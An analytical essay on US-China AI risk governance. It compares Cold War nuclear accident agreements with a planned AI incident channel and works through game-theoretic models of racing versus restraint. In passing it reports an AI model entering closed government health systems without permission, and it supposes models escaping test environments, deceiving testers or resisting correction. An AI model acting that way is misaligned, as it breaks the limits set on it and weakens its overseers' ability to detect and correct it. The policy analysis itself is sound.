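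Hidden projects are a problem for any such scheme. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo adds that if so few chips could produce superintelligence quickly, the open projects could do it far sooner, and today's race would be even more dangerous than he thinks. A commenter on the project's announcement objects that researchers may discover an algorithm that needs only modest hardware. The plan would restrict algorithmic progress, but that is harder to check than a building full of chips.

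The open data centres could become a greater danger than the hidden ones. Under the plan, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase makes an uncontrolled burst of AI progress about five times faster. A burst that would once have taken a year could take about two weeks in 2033 and a day or less in 2040. The other side would have very little time to notice a violation and decide to destroy its own economy's data centres along with its rival's. Forethought leans towards limiting chips first and allowing slow progress in software, an alternative Kokotajlo considers reasonable.

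### A pathogen or a missile

In *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, Yang (2026) questions the comparison with nuclear weapons. A handful of states own nuclear weapons, keep them in known places and control them through chains of command. Most AI risk doesn't fit that pattern, because models spread quickly across borders. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models, Chinese models' share of traffic rose from a small minority in February 2026 to a majority in September. American companies use these models too. Yang therefore prefers an early-warning system to a Cold War-style hotline.

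Comparing an AI catastrophe to a disease outbreak captures much of what a comparison to a missile attack leaves out. Both an outbreak and an AI catastrophe can begin by accident and grow before anyone recognizes them, and one country's poor precautions can endanger all the others. But many governments expect advanced AI to make them the dominant power, and none expects that of an outbreak. A country can also report a new disease without revealing a military advantage, whereas a government that reports trouble with its most capable AI system shows its rival how capable that system has become.

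## Cold War accident-prevention agreements and the US-China AI channel

A nuclear weapon can endanger its owner without any enemy attack. A bomber carrying hydrogen bombs can crash, an officer can launch a missile without orders, or a faulty warning system can falsely report an attack. These accidents are the closest nuclear counterpart to losing control of an AI system, because the trouble starts with a state's own technology. Between 1963 and 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union made six main agreements to keep an accident or a misunderstanding from starting a war.

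### From the hotline to launch notifications

The first agreement followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the American and Soviet governments came close to nuclear war while their messages took hours to arrive. American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two countries signed a memorandum in Geneva to set up the Washington–Moscow hotline, which opened that August. The so-called "red telephone" was an encrypted telegraph system, according to CCTV's *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) ("A 'turning point' for US-China AI?"). Each government had to keep its end working and deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader, but neither was required to send any.

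The Accidents Measures Agreement of September 1971 required the United States and the Soviet Union to send each other messages. It came out of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. No single event prompted it, but several accidents had shown the danger. In January 1966 an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium. Two years later another bomber crashed near the American base at Thule in Greenland, which housed an early-warning radar. Scott Sagan pointed out in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that an accident there could have looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

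Under the 1971 agreement, each side had to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of its nuclear weapons. If an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war, it had to tell the other side immediately and try to make its weapon harmless or destroy it. It also had to report immediately if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or suffered interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. Each side had to notify the other before launching missiles beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

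The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with a more frequent danger. American and Soviet warships shadowed each other, cut across each other's paths and aimed guns at each other, while aircraft flew low overhead. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past the carrier *Essex*. The United States proposed talks in 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. The agreement required captains to stay out of the other navy's formations and signal their intentions when they manoeuvred nearby. It banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships and shining searchlights at their bridges. The navies also had to exchange information about incidents through their attachés and meet every year to review them.

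The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, signed in June 1973, was much vaguer. It grew out of a Soviet proposal rather than an accident. The Soviets wanted the two powers to renounce nuclear attacks on each other, which would have undercut the American promise to defend Western Europe. American negotiators turned the proposal into a general pledge to avoid threats or force that might endanger peace, and to consult urgently if a risk of nuclear war arose.

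Relations worsened again in the early 1980s, and the American senators Sam Nunn and John Warner pressed for permanent crisis centres. Under an agreement of September 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union each opened a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in their capitals, staffed around the clock. The centres exchange technical notices, while leaders handle crisis diplomacy. In May 1988 the two governments agreed to use the centres to announce every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice must arrive at least 24 hours ahead and give the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. This closed a gap in the 1971 agreement, which had covered only test flights that went beyond the launching country's territory in the direction of the other country.

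### Locks on warheads

The United States also tried to reduce the risk of a Soviet accident without any agreement. A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. President John F. Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in June 1962, partly out of concern that allied troops or a lone officer might use the weapons without authority. That December John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, described the idea in a public speech. Americans would be safer if Soviet warheads had such locks too, so the United States had little reason to keep the principle secret.

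The designs were harder to share. Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, argues that the complexity of a safety technology affects whether a state can share it with a rival. A general description may be enough to pass on a simple idea, but a complex system requires close technical help that could expose how the weapons work. The Soviet Union eventually built its own locks, though it is unclear how much American openness contributed.

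### The arms race continued

The table lists the agreements alongside the size of the two arsenals. The American figures are rounded from declassified US government totals, and the Soviet figures from estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen.

| Year | Agreement | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Hotline | 28,000 | 4,000 |
| 1971 | Accidents Measures | 26,000 | 13,000 |
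| 1972 | Incidents at Sea | 26,500 | 14,500 |
| 1973 | Prevention of Nuclear War | 28,000 | 16,000 |
| 1987 | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | 23,500 | 38,000 |
| 1988 | Launch notification | 23,000 | 37,000 |

The US and Soviet nuclear arsenals together nearly doubled between 1963 and 1987, and the Soviet arsenal grew about ninefold. The American total fell as the United States retired short-range weapons, but the country also built up its long-range force by fitting many missiles with several warheads each.

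The superpowers also negotiated limits on weapons during these years. At the summit where they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, they restricted missile defences and froze the number of missile launchers, but not the number of warheads. These were separate bargains about the balance of forces, and they were much harder to reach. Large cuts came only with the treaties of 1987 and 1991, as the Cold War was ending. None of the accident agreements in the table limited how many warheads a government could build, so the record supports the weak conclusion (narrow cooperation on accidents) much better than the strong one.

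### Did the agreements work?

The hotline had its first serious test in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about twenty messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and American carrier aircraft took off to help it. Soviet observers might have mistaken the flights for an American intervention in the war, so Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin where the aircraft were going and why.

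Fast communication was less useful when the two sides disagreed about more than facts. In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used the hotline to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the Soviet troops, although they had just killed its leader.

The best numerical evidence comes from incidents at sea between the US and Soviet navies. Sean Lynn-Jones, in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), cites more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 in the year to June 1983. Better political relations could explain part of the fall, and the count depends on what a navy considers serious. But the Soviet navy was sending more ships further from home over this period, which should have led to more incidents. The count was also still low after relations had soured again, and officers from the two navies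 continued their reviews during those years.

The agreement had gaps. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, about 150 American and Soviet naval vessels crowded the eastern Mediterranean. Soviet ships practised attacks on the American carriers, but nobody opened fire. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea. The United States said its ships had a right of passage there, while the Soviet Union said they had entered its waters illegally. The agreement's rules for the high seas could not settle that dispute, which the two governments resolved in 1989 with a joint statement on the law.

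Governments sometimes ignored their duty to communicate. Four months after the 1973 agreement, Brezhnev warned that the Soviet Union might act alone in the Middle East, and the United States raised the alert level of its nuclear forces without consulting Moscow first. In November 1979, American warning computers mistakenly showed a training exercise as a massive Soviet attack. Washington didn't tell Moscow, and Brezhnev sent Carter a secret message complaining that such errors were extremely dangerous.

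A more encouraging case came in October 1986, when fire broke out near Bermuda on K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev informed President Ronald Reagan within about a day and assured him that there was no danger of a launch or a nuclear explosion. The Soviet leadership had been much slower to admit the accident at the Chernobyl power station that April. But the United States could also watch the submarine, so the Soviets had little to gain by staying silent.

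The routine notices have lasted longest. Under New START, the strategic weapons treaty that took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications through their risk reduction centres. When Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, it said it would still announce missile launches under the 1988 agreement. But a notice helps only if it reaches the people watching the radar. In January 1995 Norway told the Russian government in advance about a research rocket, but the news did not reach the warning crews, and President Boris Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase open before they realized the rocket was harmless.

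Nobody can count the wars that these agreements prevented. They probably prevented some collisions and misunderstandings, and they did so at very little cost.

### Why rivals could accept them

The United States and the Soviet Union could agree partly because the arrangements required little of them. The hotline needed some equipment and a few operators at each end, and the Incidents at Sea Agreement needed little more than instructions to captains and an annual meeting. Each government could therefore try an arrangement without being sure it would do much good.

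Each side also had to give the same notice that it received, and an accidental war would have ruined both. When two states gain equally, the gap between their gains in Grieco's formula is zero, so even a state that worried a great deal about relative gains could accept such an agreement. Equal gains are an ideal case, but the accident agreements came closer to it than any treaty on missile numbers.

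The negotiators also avoided anything that would have changed the balance of forces. They set no minimum distance between ships, since a minimum would have restricted one navy's surveillance more than the other's in some waters. They left out submerged submarines, so the United States could keep hunting Soviet submarines. None of the six agreements required either side to give up a weapon.

Many violations would also have been easy to see. Each country's satellites and radars could detect the other's missile launches, and a captain knew at once if another ship had come too close. So a state lost few secrets by giving notice and could not gain much by cheating.

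China has been less enthusiastic about such arrangements. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance aircraft in April 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone senior in Beijing. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Chinese officials have compared such safeguards to seat belts for speeding drivers, arguing that they make it easier for American forces to operate close to China. If Beijing thought an AI channel would similarly make it safer for the United States to race on AI, it might again fail to answer in a crisis.

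### The US-China talks on AI

According to CCTV, China's state broadcaster, the US and China agreed to hold talks on AI after President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met near San Francisco in 2023. Officials first met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and discussed the risks of AI and its international governance. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and that both countries should develop military AI prudently.

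The Lima understanding shares several features with the Cold War agreements. It applied to both sides and required neither to give up anything, as far as is known, because neither had a known plan to let an AI system order a nuclear attack. It also did not limit nuclear arsenals. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had 500 warheads in January 2024 and 600 a year later. Unlike the 1971 agreement, the understanding did not require either country to report anything.

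No second session took place before the US administration changed. When President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI. The first details came on 20 September, when the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* ("Bessent says US and China will hold further AI safety talks in Shenzhen in two months") reports that they agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency line for AI incidents. Bessent hoped the two sides would agree on the main dangers, including runaway AI agents and attacks by non-state groups.

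That list starts with loss of control. Bessent was speaking soon after the Hugging Face incident, which he blamed on OpenAI's managers. He also said that AI laboratories could slow down whenever they wanted.

Trump and Xi confirmed the plan during Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). They also agreed to create a channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The White House said that both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) nevertheless describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. The leaders had yet to settle what each government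 would have to do.

It is uncertain whether the channel was working by then. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV he understood that it had begun to operate. But in a speech on 10 November, Bessent said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Perhaps officials had opened a provisional line before agreeing on how to use it.

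Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the September talks took place within the two countries' economic and trade consultations. By contrast, naval officers ran the annual reviews under the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Linking AI to trade ensures attention from powerful officials on both sides, but it exposes the safety talks to disputes over tariffs and chips. The people who negotiate tariffs also may not know how to investigate a misbehaving model.

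### The November round

Bessent expected the Shenzhen summit to advance the dialogue. In his 10 November speech, he said the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and discuss how to keep human judgment in charge. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but there is no public sign that officials held a separate round of the dialogue. In a Caixin article published on 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) still described the round as scheduled for that month. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the leaders' conversation may have replaced the round.

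The summit produced two broad statements of principle. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails for superintelligence but "didn't get into the definition" of the minimum. The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation to suppress the technology.

Bessent gave a more specific account the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying that the two leaders want humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. This goes well beyond the Lima understanding, which dealt with nuclear weapons. Its scope is unclear, though, because Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another only of major operations. Human involvement could also mean approving every target,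 or approving a whole campaign once and letting AI conduct it.

The official Chinese account is even more general. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Its report of the meeting did not mention military decisions, a new round of the dialogue or the incident channel. The two leaders could return to these questions when they meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

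### How the AI channel compares

Like the early Cold War agreements, the planned channel would be cheap and reciprocal, and it would let the two governments try to manage accidents while they continue to compete. The plan also follows recent incidents that made the danger concrete, as the Cuban crisis did in 1962. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said that the rule about human involvement had "nothing to do with competition", and he wanted American laboratories to keep their lead.

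The AI plan differs most from the Cold War model in its working rules. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents the governments should report, or what should happen after an alert. The 1963 hotline also had no definition of a reportable incident, but it connected leaders, who could decide for themselves when a crisis was serious enough. A channel for technical accidents depends on officials recognizing them quickly. The 1971 agreement specified both the trigger for an alert, a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of war, and what officials should do next.

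A comparable test for AI is hard to write. Suppose an American company's model breaks out of its testing environment and enters the computers of a Chinese hospital. Chinese defenders might take this for an attack by the US government, the kind of misreading Christopher LaRoche warns about in an article EconoTimes cites. A rule like the one from 1971 would require the United States to send a warning at once and try to shut the model down. Without such a rule, American officials might spend the first hours arguing over whether the event was serious enough to admit.

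In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian government health statistics service that were closed to the public. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. It is unclear whether an agreement to report AI incidents would have required the United States to tell China, since the victim was a third country and the harm was small. But China might well want to know how an AI system got into a government's computers without permission.

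The case also suggests that a government may not learn of an AI accident from the company involved in time to give a prompt warning, a problem the nuclear agreements did not have. Governments owned the nuclear weapons, so their own forces could report an accident up the chain of command. But private companies run most advanced AI systems, and OpenAI apologized publicly only in late September, about three months after the intrusion. The channel would therefore need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents within hours or days.

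Each side would also struggle to check whether the other was keeping its word. A missile launch or a burning submarine is visible from outside, but a model that deceives its testers or resists correction may leave no trace beyond its developer's records, so each government would have to trust the other to report it. The channel might therefore work well for accidents that had already spread to other people's computers, but much less well for early signs of loss of control, when a warning would be most useful.

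Technical exchanges could help with those early signs. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests in the EconoTimes article that cooperation could begin with limited, non-sensitive technical information, much as the United States described its warhead locks without handing over the designs. Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods would fit this description, although China's public summary of the dialogue did not list it. Abiri points out that a notification system operates only after something has gone wrong, and argues that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. The 1971 agreement required both countries to maintain safeguards against accidents as well as report them. The AI channel has no safeguard requirement so far, and one that delayed releases would be harder to negotiate than the channel because it would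 affect the pace of the race.

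## How likely a catastrophe must be before restraint becomes rational

A government that slows down its AI developers gives up some of its chance of winning the race in return for a lower risk of catastrophe. Whether that is a good trade depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how bad it would be compared with losing. A game with made-up numbers illustrates the point at which slowing down becomes worthwhile.

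### A worked example

Two states each choose between racing and restraint. If both restrain themselves, nothing changes and each gets 0. A state that wins the race safely gets 100, and its rival, now at its mercy, gets −80. A catastrophe gives each state −500. If only one state races, the chance of catastrophe is q, and otherwise that state wins. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is p, and otherwise each is equally likely to win and so gets 10 on average (halfway between 100 and −80).

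| Outcome | Expected payoff to this state |
|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0 |
| This state races, the rival restrains | 100(1 − q) − 500q = 100 − 600q |
| This state restrains, the rival races | −80(1 − q) − 500q = −80 − 420q |
| Both race | 10(1 − p) − 500p = 10 − 510p |

If the rival restrains itself, restraint has a payoff of 0 and racing has a payoff of 100 − 600q, so restraint is better only when q exceeds 1/6, or about 17%. A state with these payoffs would accept a 10% chance of ruining everyone, itself included, but not a 20% chance.

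If the rival races, the state has to compare −80 − 420q with 10 − 510p, so its choice depends on both probabilities. The resulting game is different in each of three cases.

| Outcome | p = q = 0.1 | p = q = 0.2 | q = 0.2, p = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This state races, the rival restrains | 40 | −20 | −20 |
| Both race | −41 | −92 | −168.5 |
| This state restrains, the rival races | −122 | −164 | −164 |
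| Resulting game | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Restraint is always best |

At 10%, a state does better to race whatever its rival does. At 20%, each state does best to copy the other. In the last column, a state should hold back even if its rival races, because joining in would nearly double the danger. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern for two firms that race over time. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, both racing and restraint are stable when it is intermediate, and only restraint is stable when it is high.

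*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, analyses nearly the same game. If winning is a gain of W and catastrophe is a loss of L, restraint becomes rational once the chance of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + L). That threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post replies to Hunter Ash, who argued that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". A threshold of 50% would mean that catastrophe is no worse than winning is good, which is hard to believe if the catastrophe is human extinction.

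Ash's main worry was that a rival might secretly build an aligned superintelligence and win outright. The payoff for losing, −80 here, does not affect the 1/6 threshold, but it does affect how far a state must trust its rival. When p and q are both 0.2, a state should restrain itself only if it is at least 78% sure that its rival will too. If the payoff for losing were −400, it would need to be 91% sure. Fear of losing can therefore stop two states from reaching the better outcome, even though it doesn't turn the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

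### How much danger a second racer adds

Once a rival is racing, the total risk of catastrophe matters less than the risk a state would add by racing too. If the risk when both race (p) equals the risk when only one does (q), a state that holds back gives up its chance of winning and makes nobody safer. If q is 20%, restraint becomes the better response to a racing rival when p passes about 34%, which means the state's own racing would have to add more than about 14 percentage points.

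A second racer might not add to the risk of catastrophe. The LessWrong post assumes that the first superintelligence determines the outcome, so only the winner's success at alignment matters. On that assumption, a second racer would raise the risk only by making the eventual winner hurry.

The result changes if either project can ruin the world by itself. Two independent 20% risks combine to 36%, which is enough to make restraint best whatever the rival does. With independent risks, restraint becomes the better response to a racing rival once each project's risk exceeds 3/17, or about 17.6%. That is barely above 1/6, so the game is an assurance game only in the narrow range between the two figures. The post's author accepts in the comments that restraint could be best over a wide range of risks if a losing state's misaligned AI could still cause doom.

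Racing together could also be much more dangerous than racing alone because competition makes both sides careless. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 if one state races (q) and 0.3 if both do (p). A state gains 40 by racing against a restrained rival, but if the rival races, it gets −143 from racing and −122 from restraint. Each state then wants to race only if the other does not. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each side has a reason to commit early to racing and leave the other to back down.

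Mutual restraint may also carry some risk of catastrophe. If that risk were 5%, mutual restraint would be worth −25, and a state would prefer it to racing alone only if q exceeded 21%.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, allows for this, with illustrative catastrophe risks of 10% if neither state advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. In this example, joining a race that a rival has already started doubles the risk but is still worthwhile. Gan values survival at 1 and control over the strategic situation at a further 4, which the states divide equally if they both race. A state that joins has a 60% chance of surviving with control worth 2, an expected gain of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Its losses total 0.8, made up of 0.6 in extra development costs and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 from the lower chance of survival. The result depends heavily on valuing control at four times survival alone. If survival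 alone were worth more than 3 and control still 4, the state would do better to hold back. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides these two values.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the decisive advantage states expect from winning an AI race is also a reason not to race. A system able to defeat any army would be a mortal threat to the state that built it if that state lost control. The system's capabilities would probably have to grow extremely fast to stay ahead of every rival, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. A nuclear-armed rival might also attack the project before it was finished. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, and argue only that it would be more likely and more damaging if the assumption behind the race is correct.

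They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. This result depends largely on a further assumption, shared by their opponents, that states want above all to survive. A state that cares only about safety gains little by winning if its rival is already holding back. In the worked example, cutting the value of winning from 100 to 10 lowers the threshold for restraint from 17% to 2%. It would take a much higher risk of catastrophe to deter a government that wanted domination as an end in itself.

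Katzke and Futerman also argue that even far from perfect inspections could make cooperation possible. Their illustrative payoffs support this. A state gets 10 if both states cooperate, 2 if it defects while its rival cooperates, 1 if both defect and 0 if it cooperates while its rival defects, so it should cooperate if it thinks its rival is more than one-in-nine likely to do the same.

In another of their examples, restraint requires much more trust. The United States believes that its own superintelligence has a 10% chance of escaping control, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if the United States does not. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than human extinction. It therefore builds, because building carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20% chance. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90% sure that China would not build a superintelligence.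 A government that was 80% sure would cooperate under the first set of numbers and race under the second. So the claim about imperfect inspections holds only if governments see mutual restraint as much better than any outcome of a race, and do not regard domination by a rival as equivalent to extinction.

### Slowing down without stopping

The RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a milder choice. Both states develop AGI, and each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One state is certain to get there first and receives A, while the other receives B. Both suffer a loss, c, if either accelerates. A state that keeps to the baseline has a chance x, below 0.5, of beating an accelerating rival.

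Abraham and colleagues describe the result as a comparison between the harm from dangerous AGI and the first-mover advantage, A − B. Their algebra implies a lower threshold for cooperation, because a state that doesn't accelerate may still win. Accelerating against a baseline rival raises a state's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, so its expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B). If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16. Any shared harm above 16 then turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, even though the first-mover advantage is 80.

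In this model, a state's best response to a rival's acceleration is always to accelerate too. It incurs c whether or not it joins in, and joining in improves its chance of winning. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating states created more danger than one. With the same numbers, a state whose rival accelerates should keep to the baseline if joining in would add more than 16 to the cost. In their appendix, they dismiss the game of chicken as unrealistic, but that judgment also relies on the fixed cost. If one accelerating state imposed a cost of 10 and the other added 20, the game would be chicken.

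*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, suggests that which factors a model includes matters at least as much as the numbers. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Powerful new weapons and the option of a pre-emptive strike make the rivalry worse, but the buildup of existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

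### Leaders and laggards

The worked example treats the two states as equals. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask how a lead changes each side's interest in a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, a state gets 1 if it wins and 1 − W if it loses, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If there is a catastrophe, both states get −C instead. They set the risk of catastrophe at zero if the winner paused and at 15% if it raced, which is their own estimate based on surveys of AI researchers. They then calculate how large C must be before a state prefers to pause.

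The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with low technological uncertainty. In the right-hand column, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states choose the same policy.

| Choice | C needed when the states are level | C needed when one state leads |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses if the laggard pauses | 1.6 | Any |
| Leader pauses even if the laggard races | 8.9 | 1.4 |
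| Laggard pauses if the leader pauses | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Laggard pauses even if the leader races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

When the states are level, both race if C is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in an assurance game, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. The upper threshold is high because a second racer adds little danger. A lone racer has an 82% chance of beating its pausing rival, so the risk of catastrophe is about 12%, and the risk rises only to 15% if both race.

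When one side has a lead, the two sides pause at different values of C. Once C passes 1.4, the leader pauses even if the laggard races, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches 3.6, since cutting corners on safety is its best hope of catching up. Between those values, only the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. Above 3.6, both pause.

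In this model, however, a pause is temporary. One state still wins after both have paused, and the leader keeps its 88% chance of winning. The leader gives up very little by pausing, while the laggard accepts a probable defeat. A moratorium with no end date might reverse their interests, because the leader would lose its expected victory and the laggard would avoid its expected defeat. The finding that laggards are harder to persuade may therefore apply only to agreements that preserve the leader's advantage.

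In the model, uncertainty favours restraint because it reduces how much extra speed improves a state's chances. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds for evenly matched states from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived cost of losing control has been rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. These show that governments are willing to acknowledge the danger, but not whether any government puts C nearer to 1 or to 10, which the model's prediction depends on.

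### A model without a catastrophe

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reach a much bleaker conclusion. They describe the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma that drives alignment down to the minimum that states can get away with. Each state's security payoff is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's:

U = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

The multiplier ψ measures how intense the rivalry is. Work on alignment slows the growth of capability, so a state that invests more in alignment always lowers its own payoff.

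Catalini and colleagues' formula for security includes only capability, so a catastrophe that destroyed both states would not lower either one's score. Racing therefore follows from how they define security. Ebina's similar formula can include losses that both sides share.

Suppose racing raises a state's capability from 10 to 12. This adds 2 to its payoff whatever the rival does, even if ψ is zero and there is no rivalry. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if ψ is above 1. When ψ is 1.5, each state gets −5 if both hold back and −6 if both race. When ψ is 0.5, each gets 5 if both hold back and 6 if both race, so both prefer the race and there is no dilemma. Catalini and colleagues treat misalignment as a grave danger to the world, but they leave it out of each state's payoff.

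Their reason is that defeat by a rival is an immediate threat, while misalignment lies in the future. Governments may well think that way, but the formula assumes these priorities without testing them. Adding even a modest catastrophe to the formula can reverse the result. If racing raised the chance of a catastrophe by 5 percentage points, and the catastrophe caused a loss of 50 units, the expected loss of 2.5 would exceed the gain of 2.

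### Rulers and citizens

All these models treat a state as a single player, but a few people decide whether to race, and they may gain more from winning than their citizens would. Katzke and Futerman point out that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own society as well as over foreign armies. A ruler might welcome that power even though citizens could lose their democracy if their state won.

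In the worked example, a ruler who valued winning at 300 would race against a restrained rival until q reached 37.5%. Citizens who valued it at 20 would want restraint once q passed about 4%. If q were between those figures, the ruler would race even though doing so was against the citizens' interests.

Rulers may also have personal motives. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that superintelligence could let them live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. The post's author doubts that this influences most government officials, though it might influence the heads of AI companies.

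Elections create another difference. Roussel and colleagues note that the four-year American presidential cycle encourages short-term decisions that may conflict with the country's long-term interests. If a president gave a catastrophe half as much weight because it would probably happen under a successor, the threshold would rise from 17% to 29%. The threshold rises only if the rewards of racing arrive sooner than the danger, because a president who discounted both equally would have the same threshold as before.

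The objection therefore raises the level of danger needed for restraint, but danger still matters. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms lose only their future profits in a disaster, and observe that restraint would be easier if firms also counted the harm to society. A selfish ruler has more at stake than firms do, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the ruler too. To race alone at a 90% risk of catastrophe, a ruler would have to think winning at least nine times as good as catastrophe is bad.

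It is harder to tell whether rulers and citizens value the outcomes differently. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. American policy has not followed that view, but that may be because officials think the danger is smaller than the public does.

Some rulers may value victory less than their citizens do. Katzke and Futerman warn that control of a superintelligence could fall to one company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment. A president or party leader outside that group could lose power at home even if their country beat its foreign rival in the race.

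## Two opposing models of whether a larger shared catastrophe slows a race

In most of the games described so far, a worse catastrophe makes restraint rational at a lower level of risk. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this stops being true once a race is under way. In Tan's model, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when two racing states deploy AGI. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find nearly the opposite for two firms, with more danger making restraint easier to sustain. The results differ mostly because the models differ in whether a rival has time to respond.

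### Why the cost of catastrophe cancels out

Tan's game has two states, each able to deploy AGI at any time. The first to do so pays a cost, I, and ends the game. With probability π the AGI is aligned and worth V in total, and the second mover gets a share S of that value. Otherwise the AGI is misaligned and each state loses D. The expected payoffs are:

First mover: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second mover: SπV − (1 − π)D

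A state is indifferent between the two roles when these payoffs are equal. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, appears in both, so it drops out and leaves a threshold for V:

V_P = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

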